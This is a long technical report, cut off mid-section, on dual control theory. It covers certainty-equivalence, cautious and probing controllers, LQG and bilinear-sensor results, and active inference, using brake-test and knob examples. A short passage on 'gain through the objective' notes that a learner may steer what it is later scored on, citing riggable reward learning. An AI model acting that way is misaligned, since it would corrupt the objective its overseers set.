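# Dual control theory and learning agents that steer their own training data

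## Dual control, three kinds of controller, and three ways to gain from one's own data

Dual control is the branch of adaptive control theory that deals with systems whose behaviour the controller does not fully know at the start. A controller is anything that chooses inputs to a system to make it perform well by some measure, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a person driving a car. If the controller does not know how the system responds, every input both affects the system and produces evidence about how it responds. The input that reveals the most may give a worse immediate result than one that reveals little. The Moscow control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named the problem and gave it its first general treatment in 1960 and 1961. Machine-learning researchers call this conflict the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

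The theory matters beyond engineering because any learner that acts also influences the data it will learn from. Such a learner may do better by choosing some actions for the data they produce. Dual control lets us ask precisely when this helps and where the gain comes from.

### An unfamiliar car

A driver rents a car of a model in which 40 out of 100 cars have weak brakes, and nobody can tell her whether hers does. She is approaching a steep hill with a bend at the bottom. The *state* of the system is the car's position and speed, and her *action* is how hard she presses the brake pedal at each moment. Her *observation* is the slowing she feels, which depends on the road surface as well as the brakes, so she can't be sure from one press whether the brakes are weak. The *cost* is the total of what she wants to avoid, such as lost time, jolts and danger. Her *estimate* is her current best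 guess about the brakes. A *policy* is a rule that specifies her action for every possible sequence of observations.

Suppose that braking early on the hill carries a penalty of 3 units for lost time, whether the brakes are strong or weak. Braking late carries no penalty with strong brakes and a penalty of 10 units with weak ones. On the flat stretch before the hill, she can also test the brakes by pressing the pedal hard. The test adds a penalty of half a unit for discomfort and doesn't help her reach her destination, but its result is correct nine times in ten.

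### What Feldbaum proposed

In the 1950s, engineers were already building controllers that adjust themselves. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the motivation to autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which meet such a wide range of flying conditions that fixed settings would limit them to a small part of that range. A self-adjusting autopilot learned from whatever data the flight happened to produce, while Feldbaum made producing the data part of the design problem.

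He did so in a series of papers in a Soviet automation journal. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) compared the problems of communication theory with those of automatic control, introduced the idea of dual control, and posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal closed-loop system (one that feeds measurements back into later actions). *Dual control theory. II* (Feldbaum, 1960) derived the optimal algorithm in general form. *Theory of dual control* (Feldbaum, 1961) worked through the cases of keeping a linear system steady with the smallest mean-square error and searching automatically for the lowest point of a parabola-shaped response. A later overview, *A New Heuristic Approach for Dual Control*, says that actions in such problems "must be investigators to some degree, but also directors to some degree".

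The *dual effect* makes this possible. An action has a dual effect if it changes future uncertainty as well as the state or the cost, as the driver's test press does. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) point out in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* that a controller can learn actively, by experiment, only if its actions have a dual effect.

### The exact solution and why it is rarely computable

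Dynamic programming solves a sequence of decisions backwards, finding the best last action for every situation that might arise, then the best action before that, and so on to the start. This requires the description of each situation to include everything that bears on future costs. The car's position and speed are not enough, because two drivers at the same position and speed should act differently if they hold different opinions about the brakes. The description must therefore include the driver's opinion too. The *belief state* is the learner's probability distribution over what it does not know, treated as the state of the decision problem. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, calls it the hyperstate.

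Write *b* for the belief state (together with any physical state the controller can see), *u* for the action, *g* for the expected immediate cost and *b′* for the belief state after the next observation. The *cost-to-go* V(*b*) is the expected total cost from *b* onwards if every later action is optimal. It obeys the Bellman equation:

V(*b*) = minimum over *u* of { g(*b*, *u*) + expected value of V(*b′*) }

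Learning enters through the second term. An action that leads to more useful beliefs lowers the expected V(*b′*), so the minimization already accounts for the value of learning without a separate curiosity bonus.

Let *p* be the driver's probability that the brakes are weak. On the hill, braking early costs 3 and braking late costs 10*p* on average, so V(*p*) is the smaller of the two, and she should brake late only if *p* is below 0.3. With no test, *p* is 0.4 and her expected cost is 3. Among 100 such cars, the test flags 36 of the 40 with weak brakes and wrongly flags 6 of the 60 with strong brakes. For the 42 flagged cars, the chance of weak brakes is about 0.86, so the driver brakes early at a cost of 3. For the other 58, it is about 0.07, so she brakes late at an expected cost of about 0.69. The average cost over all 100 cars is 1.66. Adding 0.5 for the test brings this to 2.16, which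 is less than the 3 she would expect without it, so she should test.

Problems of realistic size cannot be solved this way. A belief is a distribution over every possible value of every unknown, and Åström notes that even storing the function V becomes a major difficulty. Even when the distribution is Gaussian, so that means and covariances describe it completely, a belief about ten parameters takes 10 means and 55 variances and covariances. A table of V with ten grid points for each of these 65 numbers would need 10 to the power 65 entries. Åström put the limit for a numerical solution at one unknown parameter, or two at the most, and reported that the intense interest in the general theory in the 1960s had ended in despair.

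Besides storage, Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, attribute the difficulty to alternating between minimising and averaging. The best last action depends on what the learner will have observed, the average over those observations depends on the action before, and each further step nests another minimisation and average inside the last. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show that an exact algebraic solution is out of reach even for a linear system with one unknown gain and only two actions to choose. The best second action is a ratio of polynomials in the unknown gain, and the average needed to choose the first action has no closed form. They could still estimate that average by random sampling, but knew of no success with this method over longer horizons in continuous state spaces.

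A few special cases do have solutions. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit one for a worst-case version with a single input, in which an opponent picks the disturbances and the unknown parameters. The policy adds a random component while data are scarce and drops it once there are enough. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) computes the policy for one unknown parameter on a grid of 121 by 81 belief states and 401 possible inputs, after replacing the Gaussian noise with noise that takes one of two equally likely values. The computed policy differed from the non-experimenting one where the estimate was close to zero and the uncertainty was large. There, the non-experimenting input would have been too small to reveal much.

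Everyone else approximates the exact solution. Bar-Shalom and Tse expanded the cost-to-go around a nominal path, which let them handle a 20-period problem with six unknown parameters in about 45 seconds on a 1970s computer. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, describes a common shortcut, which is to start from a controller that does not experiment and add a term to its cost function that rewards accurate estimates. Klenske and Hennig remark that "dual control" now refers to both the exact solution and these approximations.

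### Three controllers

A *certainty-equivalence controller* acts as if its current estimate were the truth. The hire-car driver of this type thinks the brakes are probably strong, so she acts as if they are and brakes late. Her expected cost is 4. She learns something from the braking, but only as a by-product, which Klenske and Hennig call "purely passive" learning.

A *cautious controller* allows for present uncertainty when choosing its next action but ignores what it will learn from that action. Given a 40 per cent chance of weak brakes, the cautious driver calculates an average loss of 4 for braking late and 3 for braking early, and brakes early. A well-known problem with this approach is that a controller unsure of the effect of its inputs keeps them small, which produces poor data, so the uncertainty persists. Åström describes the "turn-off effect", in which the control signal stays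 at zero for long periods.

A *probing controller* accepts a cost now to learn something useful later. The test adds half a unit to the probing driver's cost but brings her expected total down to 2.16. Unlike the cautious driver, she takes into account observations she has not yet made, by working out how probable each test result is and what she would do after it. Bar-Shalom and Tse reserve the term "closed-loop" for controllers that make this calculation and call those that use only past measurements "feedback" controllers.

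Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, concluded from two solved problems that a control law may need terms for both caution and probing outside the standard case of a linear system with quadratic costs. Bar-Shalom and Tse give each its own term in the cost. Their caution term covers the uncertainty that the present action cannot reduce, although the action affects how much that uncertainty adds to the cost. Their probing term covers the uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are made, which the present action can reduce. The two often conflict, with caution calling for a smaller input and probing for a larger one.

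Industry mostly used the simple designs. Åström reports certainty-equivalence regulators running on paper machines, an ore crusher and a supertanker's autopilot, all without deliberately varying the control signal to learn about the system.

### Why the estimate cannot move in a chosen direction

Even if the driver wants to believe that her brakes are strong, she cannot pick a test that will raise her belief on average. The hard press moves her probability that they are strong from 0.40 to 0.86 in 42 cases out of 100 and to 0.07 in the other 58, which gives a weighted average of 0.40. The average is also 0.40 for a useless test, which always leaves her at 0.40, and for a perfect test, which moves her to 1 in 40 cases out of 100 and to 0 in the other 60.

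This holds for any learner that updates by Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence. If the driver expected her probability to be higher after the test, she would already have grounds for raising it. Her probability is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known now, is its present value.

The simplest dual control problem shows what is left for the action to influence. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a controller that chooses an input *u* and observes *y* = θ*u* + noise, where θ is an unknown constant and the noise has variance 1. The belief about θ is Gaussian with mean *m* and variance *P*. After one observation they become:

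*m′* = *m* + √η · *w*  and  *P′* = *P* − η,  with η = *P*²*u*² / (1 + *P* *u*²)

Here *w* is a standard Gaussian variable. The input appears only in η, the amount by which the variance falls. Starting from *P* = 1, an input of 1 halves the variance and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth. The stronger input also tends to move the estimate further, but the estimate is as likely to go up as down, so the controller can choose how much it learns but not the direction in which its estimate moves. Reversing the sign of the input has no effect on either the variance or the distribution of the new estimate.

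The general claim concerns averages, and a learner can still choose how the chances are distributed around the average. For example, a test could raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.55 nine times in ten and lower it to 0.05 the tenth time. The movement averages zero only by the driver's own probabilities. A mechanic who knows that the brakes are weak expects the hard press to raise the driver's probability from 0.40 to about 0.78, because evidence tends to move beliefs toward the truth. The claim also assumes that the driver updates correctly, accounting for how she obtained the data, and that the fact she is estimating doesn't change. If pressing the pedal wore the brakes down, she could expect her estimate to move, because the condition of the brakes would be changing.

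### Free information does not hurt a consistent optimiser

The *value of information* is the reduction in expected future cost that an observation brings. For the hard press it is 3 minus 1.66, or 1.34 units, so the test is worth making if it adds no more than that to the driver's cost. The value can also be zero. If a light tap on the pedal were right only 55% of the time, it would leave her probability at about 0.45 or 0.35, depending on the result. Both are above the 0.3 threshold for braking early, so she would brake early either way.

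The value of an observation cannot be negative if the observation is free and the learner will go on optimising the same objective. A complete plan says what to do after every possible observation. Its expected cost is the average of its costs under each possible truth, weighted by the probability of that truth, so it is a linear function of the belief. On a graph of cost against *p*, "brake early" is a flat line at 3 and "brake late" is a line that rises from 0 to 10. The optimal cost-to-go V(*b*) is the lowest expected cost of any plan at belief *b*. It is therefore concave, because the lower edge of a set of straight lines can bend only downwards. A free observation replaces the present belief *b* with a spread of possible beliefs *b′* whose average is *b* (the martingale property). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over that spread is at most its value at the centre,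 so the expected value of V(*b′*) is at most V(*b*).

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson do find negative values of information. They allow the cost-to-go to be any reasonable function of the belief, including functions that no optimising controller would generate, such as *m*² + λ*P*. An observation that cuts the variance *P* by η raises the average of *m*² by η and lowers λ*P* by λη, so when λ is below 1 the learner is worse off for knowing more. But *m*² + *P* is the expected square of θ, which is linear in the belief, and *P* is concave. Subtracting (1 − λ)*P* to get *m*² + λ*P* therefore gives a convex function, which cannot be the minimum expected cost over any set of plans. The value of information can be negative here only because the cost-to-go assumes that the information won't be used optimally later.

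In ordinary life, people usually have reason to avoid information when their aims will change before they act on it. A man on a diet may prefer not to learn at noon that there is cake in the fridge, because his priorities will be different at midnight. The owner of a badly designed controller that overreacts to new data would have a similar reason to keep data from it.

### Knowledge, world and objective

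So far, the driver has benefited from steering her own data only by learning about her brakes, which stay the same. Learners in other settings can benefit in other ways, and the differences are easy to miss because in each case the learner acts, its data change, and its results improve. The following classification is this report's own and is not standard in control theory.

*Gain through knowledge* occurs when a learner benefits from steering its data because it learns more about a fact it cannot change, as in the brake test. The martingale property applies in full here, and the learner can benefit only by becoming better informed.

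*Gain through the world* arises when an agent's action makes the thing it predicts or controls easier to predict or control. For example, a baker who has to forecast each morning which loaves will sell can bake only one kind. His forecasts become much more accurate because he has removed the variety that made sales hard to predict, though he has learned nothing new about his customers' tastes.

*Gain through the objective* occurs when the action changes what the learner will later be scored on or pursue. A student who persuades her teacher to test only the chapter she has already read will get a better mark without knowing more of the subject or finding any of it easier. A related formal notion is the riggable learning process, in which the expected result of learning a reward function depends on the agent's own policy.

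Two questions help distinguish these sources of gain. The first is whether the action would still help if the learner already knew the relevant fact. The brake test would not, but cutting his range helps the baker even if he knows his customers perfectly. The second is whether the action would still help if the original standard stayed in force. The student's persuasion would not have helped her on an examination of the whole book. A single action can also combine several sources of gain. A driver who makes repeated hard stops with new brake pads learns how they perform and also beds them in, which makes them perform better.

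### Absent incentives and undetected ones

*Incentive-free learning* is learning in which no action is chosen for its effect on the learner's own future data. The certainty-equivalence controller and the cautious controller both fit this definition, because neither takes later observations into account when selecting an input. Their inputs still have a dual effect because they influence what the controllers observe, so either controller can end up with bad data even though it did not select its inputs to produce that data.

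A learner may leave its data alone because it has nothing to gain from steering them. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson describe cases where this happens even though the dual effect is present. If the cost-to-go is *m*² + λ*P* with λ equal to 1, the input still alters the variance, but the expected changes in the two terms cancel. The expected future cost therefore does not depend on the input, and the certainty-equivalent input is optimal for that step. The same is true of a cost that counts only variance above some threshold, once the variance has fallen below it.

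The cautious driver, by contrast, has an incentive to test but does not detect it. A test would lower her expected cost from 3 to 2.16, but she passes it up because her method of choosing doesn't account for the value of a future observation. In Klenske and Hennig's treatment, the cautious controller is exactly optimal when only one action remains, since no later decision could use what the action reveals. With one more step, the same formula can miss an available gain.

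The two situations look alike from the outside because neither learner experiments. But if an incentive to experiment already exists, better planning, a longer horizon or selection by results can lead to experiments. For example, a hire firm that kept only the drivers with the lowest total costs would come to employ drivers who test their brakes, even if none of them had ever calculated what a test is worth. Without such an incentive, neither planning nor selection would favour experimenting.

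## Sensors that do and do not depend on the controller's actions

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, a standard problem in control theory, the controller's actions don't change how much it will learn, so it gains nothing by steering its own data. The next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus a random disturbance (linear). The cost is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the action (quadratic), and the disturbances and sensor noise follow a bell curve (Gaussian). The controller knows all the weights and is uncertain only about the state, which it observes through a noisy sensor. An autopilot that knows exactly how a ship responds to the rudder but has a noisy compass faces roughly this problem.

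Whether experimenting is worthwhile depends on the sensor. It can be worthwhile if the sensor gives a clear reading only when the controller acts strongly. In that case, a certainty-equivalence controller may do no better in the long run than a controller with no sensor.

### Why actions do not affect uncertainty in LQG

With one state *x* and one action *u*, the problem is:

*x′* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *w*  and  *y* = *Cx* + *v*

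Here *x′* is the next state, *w* is a disturbance with variance *W*, *y* is the reading and *v* is sensor noise with variance σ². The controller pays *Qx*² + *Ru*² at each step and gets the reading after it has acted. Its belief about *x* is Gaussian, with mean x̂ (the estimate) and variance Σ. The Kalman filter, which is the exact Bayesian update for this problem, changes the variance as follows:

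Σ′ = *A*²Σ + *W* − *A*²*C*²Σ² / (*C*²Σ + σ²)

The first two terms give the uncertainty that would remain without a reading, and the last term is the part that the reading removes. The action *u* does not appear in any of the terms. A push moves the state, but the size of the push is known, so the controller shifts its estimate by the same amount and the error in the estimate does not change.

The reading *y* does not appear either, so an engineer can work out all the variances before switching the controller on. For example, if *A* = 0.9 and *W*, *C* and σ² are all 1, the variance without readings settles at *W*/(1 − *A*²), or 5.26. Once the sensor is on, the variance falls to 1.68, 1.51 and 1.49 over three steps and settles at 1.48, whether the controller pushes hard or does nothing.

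The expected value of *x*² is x̂² + Σ. Since no action affects Σ, the controller can only influence the part of the cost that depends on x̂. Certainty equivalence is therefore optimal, and the best action is *u* = *K*x̂, where *K* is the same gain the controller would use if it observed the state exactly.

The gain comes from the Riccati equation, whose solution *P* is the future cost per unit of squared state under the best control. With *B* = 1, *Q* = 0.44, *R* = 1 and no cost term that multiplies the state by the action (*S* = 0), the solution is *P* = 0.8. The added cost per unit of squared deviation from the best action is *N* = *R* + *B*²*P* = 1.8, and the gain is *K* = −*ABP*/*N* = −0.4. The controlled system multiplies the expected state by *D* = *A* + *BK* = 0.5 at each step, compared with *A* = 0.9 without control.

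Information is still valuable in this problem, even though the controller never experiments. The long-run cost per step is *PW* + *NK*²Σ, or 0.8 + 0.288Σ. The cost is 0.80 with a perfect sensor, 1.23 with the noisy sensor and 2.32 with no sensor, so the noisy sensor lowers the cost by 1.09 units per step. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that in every non-degenerate LQG problem, the reduction in cost relative to the best open-loop policy (a sequence of actions chosen in advance) grows in proportion to the number of steps.

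### The 1974 theorem and its correction

*Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974) extended this reasoning to other sensors. Its theorem covers linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and any sensor whose reading depends only on the state and noise. In this setting, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the actions have no dual effect of second order, meaning that past actions do not affect the variance of the belief after each reading.

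The "if" half is correct, because the LQG argument requires only that actions don't affect the variance. Almost fifty years later, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) found in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* that the "only if" half is false.

The original proof splits the expected future cost into a part that the certainty-equivalent action minimises and a part that depends on future uncertainty. If that action also minimises the total, then either the uncertainty part does not depend on the action, or the same action minimises it too. Bar-Shalom and Tse ruled out the second case because the certainty-equivalent action changes with the weight *R* on control effort, while the uncertainty part does not. But if the estimate is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero for every *R*, and zero can minimise the uncertainty part too.

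Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample runs for three steps. The sensor outputs nothing at odd steps, and at even steps it outputs only whether the state is positive or negative. The state starts with mean zero, so the certainty-equivalent first action is zero. Zero is also the most informative action, because the sign of the state is most informative when both signs are equally likely, and any other action makes one of them more likely.

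For example, suppose the state has a variance of 2 before the second reading. Observing the sign reduces the variance to 0.73 on average if the controller doesn't push, but only to 1.12 if it pushes the mean one standard deviation away from zero. The actions therefore have a dual effect, but the certainty-equivalence controller is still optimal because the action it chooses is also the most informative one.

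Derpich and Yüksel replace the old condition with a weaker one that still guarantees certainty equivalence. The original requires that no possible sequence of actions changes the uncertainty, while theirs requires only that the average squared estimation error is the same for every policy in some set that includes the optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. Their example is a sensor that is perfect while the state stays within certain limits and noisy outside them. A large enough control action would push the state outside the limits. But when disturbances are bounded, the optimal controller never lets the state leave them, so the possibility of noisy readings doesn't affect how it should act.

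Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson (2014), in *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control*, study control over a communication link. The sensor sees the state perfectly but can send the controller only one of a fixed number of symbols at each step. The controller's actions affect how well these symbols describe the state, so there is a dual effect. If the engineer can design the encoder (the rule for choosing symbols) and the controller together without restrictions, the best pair still uses certainty-equivalent actions. A type of encoder that the researchers call "controls-forgetting" is enough to achieve this optimum. If the encoder or the controller is restricted, for example by limiting the actions to a short list, certainty equivalence can stop being optimal.

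A dual effect creates an incentive to experiment only if some other action would yield more useful information than the action the controller would choose anyway, and that information would be worth the extra control cost. The shape of the cost-to-go can also remove the incentive, as in Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson's case where two effects of the input cancel.

### A sensor that needs a push

Maynard-Zhang and colleagues make a small change to LQG that does create an incentive. They multiply the sensor's signal by the action:

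*y* = *uCx* + *v*

A resistance meter, for example, measures a voltage equal to the current times the resistance, so with no current the reading is pure noise. *A*, *B* and *C* are still known, so the controller does not have to learn the dynamics.

The Kalman filter still gives the exact belief, but the variance now depends on the action:

Σ′ = *A*²Σ + *W* − *F*,  with *F* = *A*²*u*²*C*²Σ² / (*u*²*C*²Σ + σ²)

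*F* is the variance that the reading removes. It is zero when *u* is zero and rises as *u* moves away from zero in either direction.

This can trap the certainty-equivalence controller in a cycle of small actions. It sets *u* = *K*x̂, so a small estimate leads to a small action, which produces a reading that is mostly noise. The filter rightly gives that reading little weight, so the next estimate is likely to be small too. Meanwhile, disturbances keep moving the true state. If the initial estimate is exactly zero, the action is zero at every step, so the controller never gets any information and performs identically to the open-loop policy. The inputs stay small here because the estimate is small, whereas in Åström's "turn-off effect" they stay small because the controller is uncertain.

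Maynard-Zhang and colleagues summarise the strength of this feedback in one number:

*q* = *A*²*K*²*C*²Σ̄² / σ²

Σ̄ is the variance without readings, *W*/(1 − *A*²). When the estimate is near zero and the variance is near Σ̄, a certainty-equivalent action removes about *q*x̂² of variance. As in the one-parameter problem above, the variance of the next estimate equals the variance that the reading removes. The expected square of the next estimate is therefore about (*D*² + *q*)x̂², where *D*² reflects control shrinking the estimate and *q* reflects new information pushing it away from zero. A less noisy sensor raises *q*.

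### What information earns and what it costs

The comparison between policies rests on an exact formula. The expected saving of any policy over the best open-loop policy is the sum, over all steps, of the expected value of:

Γ*F* − *N*(*u* − *K*x̂)²

This is the regret of the open-loop policy, the extra cost of using it instead. The first term is the benefit of the information, and the second is the penalty for departing from the certainty-equivalent action. Γ is how much removing one unit of variance now reduces total future cost. Far from the end of the run, Γ equals *NK*²/(1 − *A*²), which is 1.52 in the example above.

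A certainty-equivalence controller never incurs the penalty, so its saving can't be negative. But it gets only the information its actions happen to produce, which may be almost none.

From this formula, Maynard-Zhang and colleagues derive four thresholds for *q*. With *S* = 0, they are:

- *q*₁ = (1 − *A*²)*K*²*R*/*Q*, which is 0.07 in the example
- *q*₂ = (1 − *A*²)(1 − *D*²) / (2(1 − *AD*)), which is 0.13
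- *q*₃ = 1 − *D*², which is 0.75
- *q*₄ = 2*e*^γ − *D*², which is 3.31 (γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577)

*W* and *C* still equal 1, so *q* is 3.59 divided by the variance of the sensor noise, and each range of *q* corresponds to a range of noise. In the table, "bounded" means the total saving over the open-loop policy stays below a fixed number however long the run lasts. "Growing" means the total saving rises at least in proportion to the number of steps.

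| Information strength *q* | Noise variance σ² | Saving from certainty equivalence | Saving from the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Above 52 | Bounded | Bounded |
| 0.07 to 0.13 | 28 to 52 | Bounded | Not settled |
| 0.13 to 0.75 | 4.8 to 28 | Bounded | Growing |
| 0.75 to 3.31 | 1.1 to 4.8 | Not settled | Growing |
| Above 3.31 | Below 1.1 | Growing, unless the first estimate is zero | Growing |

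Below 0.07, the sensor is too noisy for any policy to benefit much. The saving at each step is at most the expected fall in *P*x̂² from that step to the next. These falls sum to at most *P* times the square of the first estimate, so no policy can save more than that in total. Actions have a dual effect throughout this range, but the controller has no lasting incentive to use it.

When *q* is between 0.13 and 0.75, a certainty-equivalence controller misses an available gain. If *q* is 0.5, for example, the expected square of the controller's estimate falls by about a quarter at each step, to about 0.3% of its initial value after 20 steps. The information the controller gets shrinks at the same rate, so its long-run cost per step is 2.32, the same as with no sensor. The optimal policy's advantage over it keeps growing.

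Certainty equivalence is unsettled for *q* between 0.75 and 3.31 because averages are misleading there. When the controller's estimate is near zero, each step multiplies it by roughly *D* + √*q* · *Z*, where *Z* is a new standard Gaussian draw. If *q* is 1, the expected square of this multiplier is 1.25, so the expected square of the estimate grows. But the multiplier's typical size, measured by the geometric mean, is only about 0.6. The estimate therefore shrinks towards zero in most runs, while a few very large estimates raise the average. The multiplier's typical size reaches 1 when *q* is about 3.3, close to the threshold above which Maynard-Zhang and colleagues can guarantee a growing saving.

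Their simulations suggest that the upper threshold is near the real boundary. They set *A* to 0.8 and most other constants to 1, varied the sensor noise, and ran each policy 2,000 times. The certainty-equivalence controller began to noticeably outperform the open-loop policy around *q*₄, not *q*₃.

### When to probe

Nobody has found the optimal policy for this problem. To show that it must do well above *q*₂, Maynard-Zhang and colleagues construct a simple probing controller that does well, since the optimal policy can't be worse. It takes the certainty-equivalent action except when three conditions hold:

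- it has not probed in the last few steps
- its estimate is close to zero
- its variance is close to Σ̄, so it has little information left from earlier readings

If all three hold, it adds a fixed amount to the action. It also stops probing near the end of the run, when too little time is left to use the information.

In the example with *q* = 0.5, suppose the estimate is zero and the controller adds a push of 0.25. The penalty is 1.8 × 0.25², or 0.11 units. The reading removes 0.19 units of variance, which is worth 0.28 units of penalty, so the benefit of the push immediately exceeds its penalty.

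With *q* = 0.13, the same push adds 0.11 to the loss, but its own reading reduces later loss by only 0.08. The push can still break even because it and the reading move the estimate away from zero, so the next few certainty-equivalent actions are larger and produce better readings without adding further loss. For very small pushes, the first reading offsets 68% of the added loss and later readings offset the rest. The threshold *q*₂ is the value of *q* at which the total reduction equals the added loss. At *q* = 0.5, a very small push eventually reduces later loss by more than nine times the amount it adds.

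The simulations are consistent with this account. The probing controller began to beat the open-loop policy around *q*₂. At lower values, its probes did more harm than good, and at high values it did about as well as certainty equivalence, whose actions were already informative. A simulated system with three states and three actions showed the same pattern, although the proofs cover only systems with one state and one action.

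The controller benefits here by learning about the state. It already knows how its own pushes move the state, but it doesn't know the accumulated effect of past disturbances, which its actions cannot change. If it could observe the state perfectly, a probe would add 1.8 units to its loss per squared unit of push and bring no benefit.

### Computing better actions

The problem is hard even over two steps. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, study a more general sensor whose reading is (*C*₀ + *C*₁*u*)*x* plus noise, so that some of the signal may be there without a push. The "separation principle" in their title is the LQG result that an engineer can design the estimator and the controller separately. The last action should still be the certainty-equivalent one, but for the action before it the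 controller has to minimise:

α*u*² + 2β*u*x̂ + γ / ((*C*₀ + *C*₁*u*)² + κ)

The Greek letters are positive constants in this example, and γ is no longer Euler's constant. The first two terms form the usual parabola, which is lowest at the certainty-equivalent action. The third term is the cost of the remaining uncertainty, and it is highest where *C*₀ + *C*₁*u* = 0, because the sensor gives no information there. If the certainty-equivalent action falls at that point and the sensor noise is low enough, that action is a local maximum of the total cost.

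In the numerical example, when the blind spot coincides with the certainty-equivalent action, that action is −0.05 and leaves an uncertainty cost of 0.66. Moving the action by 0.2 in either direction adds 0.09 to the control cost but cuts the uncertainty cost to 0.11. Both directions are equally good, so there are two optimal actions. As the blind spot moves further from the certainty-equivalent action, the advantage of deviating disappears.

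Sattar and colleagues have no formula for the optimal policy over more than two steps, but they give a sufficient condition under which no policy can lose track of the state. The condition is that the part of the sensor that works without input from the controller can reveal the whole state by itself and is independent, in a precise sense, of the part that needs that input. A designer who cannot build a probing controller might therefore add a second sensor.

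*Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) computes approximate policies for longer runs. The controller plans several steps ahead, takes the first action, updates its belief with the new reading and plans again. The plan tracks both the estimate and its variance, so the controller can choose an action that worsens the state now but makes the estimate more accurate later. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) describes this as another kind of separation, in which the controller first computes its belief and then chooses an action based on the whole belief, not only the estimate.

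To keep the calculation manageable, the planner assumes that every future reading will match its prediction exactly. In the plan, readings therefore reduce the variance but never change the estimate. This makes information look more valuable than it is, because control effort is still needed to correct an error once it is known. In the one-state example above, the planner would value a unit of variance at *Q*, or 0.44 per step, when the correct value is *NK*², or 0.288.

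The planner still did better in simulation, where Cao and colleagues measured the costs each controller actually incurred. They ran two systems, each with six state variables and three inputs, for 300 steps and averaged the results over ten trials. The planner's total cost was 16.9% lower than the certainty-equivalence controller's in a randomly generated system and 38.8% lower in a system of three blocks resembling objects that the controller pushes around. The planner's input cost was higher in both systems. In the three-block system, it was 146, compared with 54 for the certainty-equivalence controller, but its state-error cost was 423, compared with 876.

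These gains shrank when the objective penalized inputs heavily, when the sensor worked well without any action by the controller, or when the system was stable enough to settle by itself. The planner is also not guaranteed to find the best plan. When Cao and colleagues started its search from the certainty-equivalent plan, the search sometimes got stuck on a much worse plan than when they started it from random actions.

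### An objective that rewards information

The controllers discussed so far value information only for the costs it saves. Active inference, a framework for modelling and building agents, adds a reward for information itself. The agent chooses actions that minimise its "expected free energy", which is lower when the agent expects to make observations it prefers or to learn more about the state.

In the LQG setting it does not. The information reward, which researchers in the field call epistemic value, is the mutual information between the state and the next reading. For one state and one sensor it is:

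½ ln(1 + *C*²Σ / σ²)

Epistemic value depends on the variance of the belief but not on its mean, and in LQG an action can change only the mean. Every action therefore earns the same epistemic reward, and the agent acts as if there were no such reward. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, credits the proof to Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries and points out that control theorists already knew the result as certainty equivalence. In dual control terms, the agent's actions have no second-order dual effect because they cannot change the variance.

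Corva restores the incentive by letting the sensor noise depend on the state, as when a sign is easier to read from nearby. In his example, an agent can stay at position 0 or move to position 2, and its variance before the reading is 2 either way. If the noise variance is always 1, either action yields 0.55 nats of information. If the noise variance is 1 plus the square of the position, staying still yields 0.55 nats but moving yields only 0.17, which gives the agent a reason to stay.

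He also simulated two agents in a maze, where a cue shows which arm holds the reward. The agents differed only in their model of the cue. One model correctly treated the cue as easier to read from nearby, while the other treated its noise as constant. Both agents set off towards the arm that initially seemed more likely to hold the reward, which was also where the cue was. The agent with the accurate model read the cue, found that the reward was in the other arm and crossed over, while the other agent stayed where it was.

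Epistemic value matches the dual effect exactly for a single sensor reading, at least for the approximate Gaussian belief that Corva's agent maintains. With several readings at once, the match can fail. Corva constructs a case with two sensor channels in which one becomes clearer as the other becomes noisier. The action changes what the agent learns about each part of the state, but the total amount of information stays the same, so the agent's information reward is the same for every action.

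An information reward also differs from the value of information because it counts even useless facts. An active-inference driver would earn a small reward even for the light tap on the brake pedal, and might accept some discomfort to get that reward.

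## One unknown parameter: the three controllers compared

The controllers in the LQG problem and its variants know what their actions will do and are unsure only of the state. A different difficulty arises when the controller does not know how strongly the system responds, or even in which direction. One unknown number is enough to show it. Suppose a technician has to bring a meter reading to 1 by turning an unmarked knob, which springs back to zero after each attempt. The reading is:

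*y* = θ*u* + noise

Here *u* is how far she turns the knob and θ is the unknown response per unit of turn. The noise has variance 1, and the loss on each attempt is (*y* − 1)². Her belief about θ is Gaussian with mean *m* and variance *P*. Because the knob springs back, one attempt affects the next only through what she learns from it.

Economists studied this problem early, with a policy instrument in place of the knob. Prescott (1972), in *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, described a trade-off between stabilising the output and experimenting to learn the slope. He concluded that experimenting becomes important when the slope is very uncertain.

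### What caution and certainty equivalence do

The expected cost of turning the knob by *u* is:

(*mu* − 1)² + *Pu*² + 1

The first term is the miss she would expect if her estimate were exactly right. The second comes from her uncertainty about θ and grows with the size of the turn. The 1 is the noise, which she cannot reduce.

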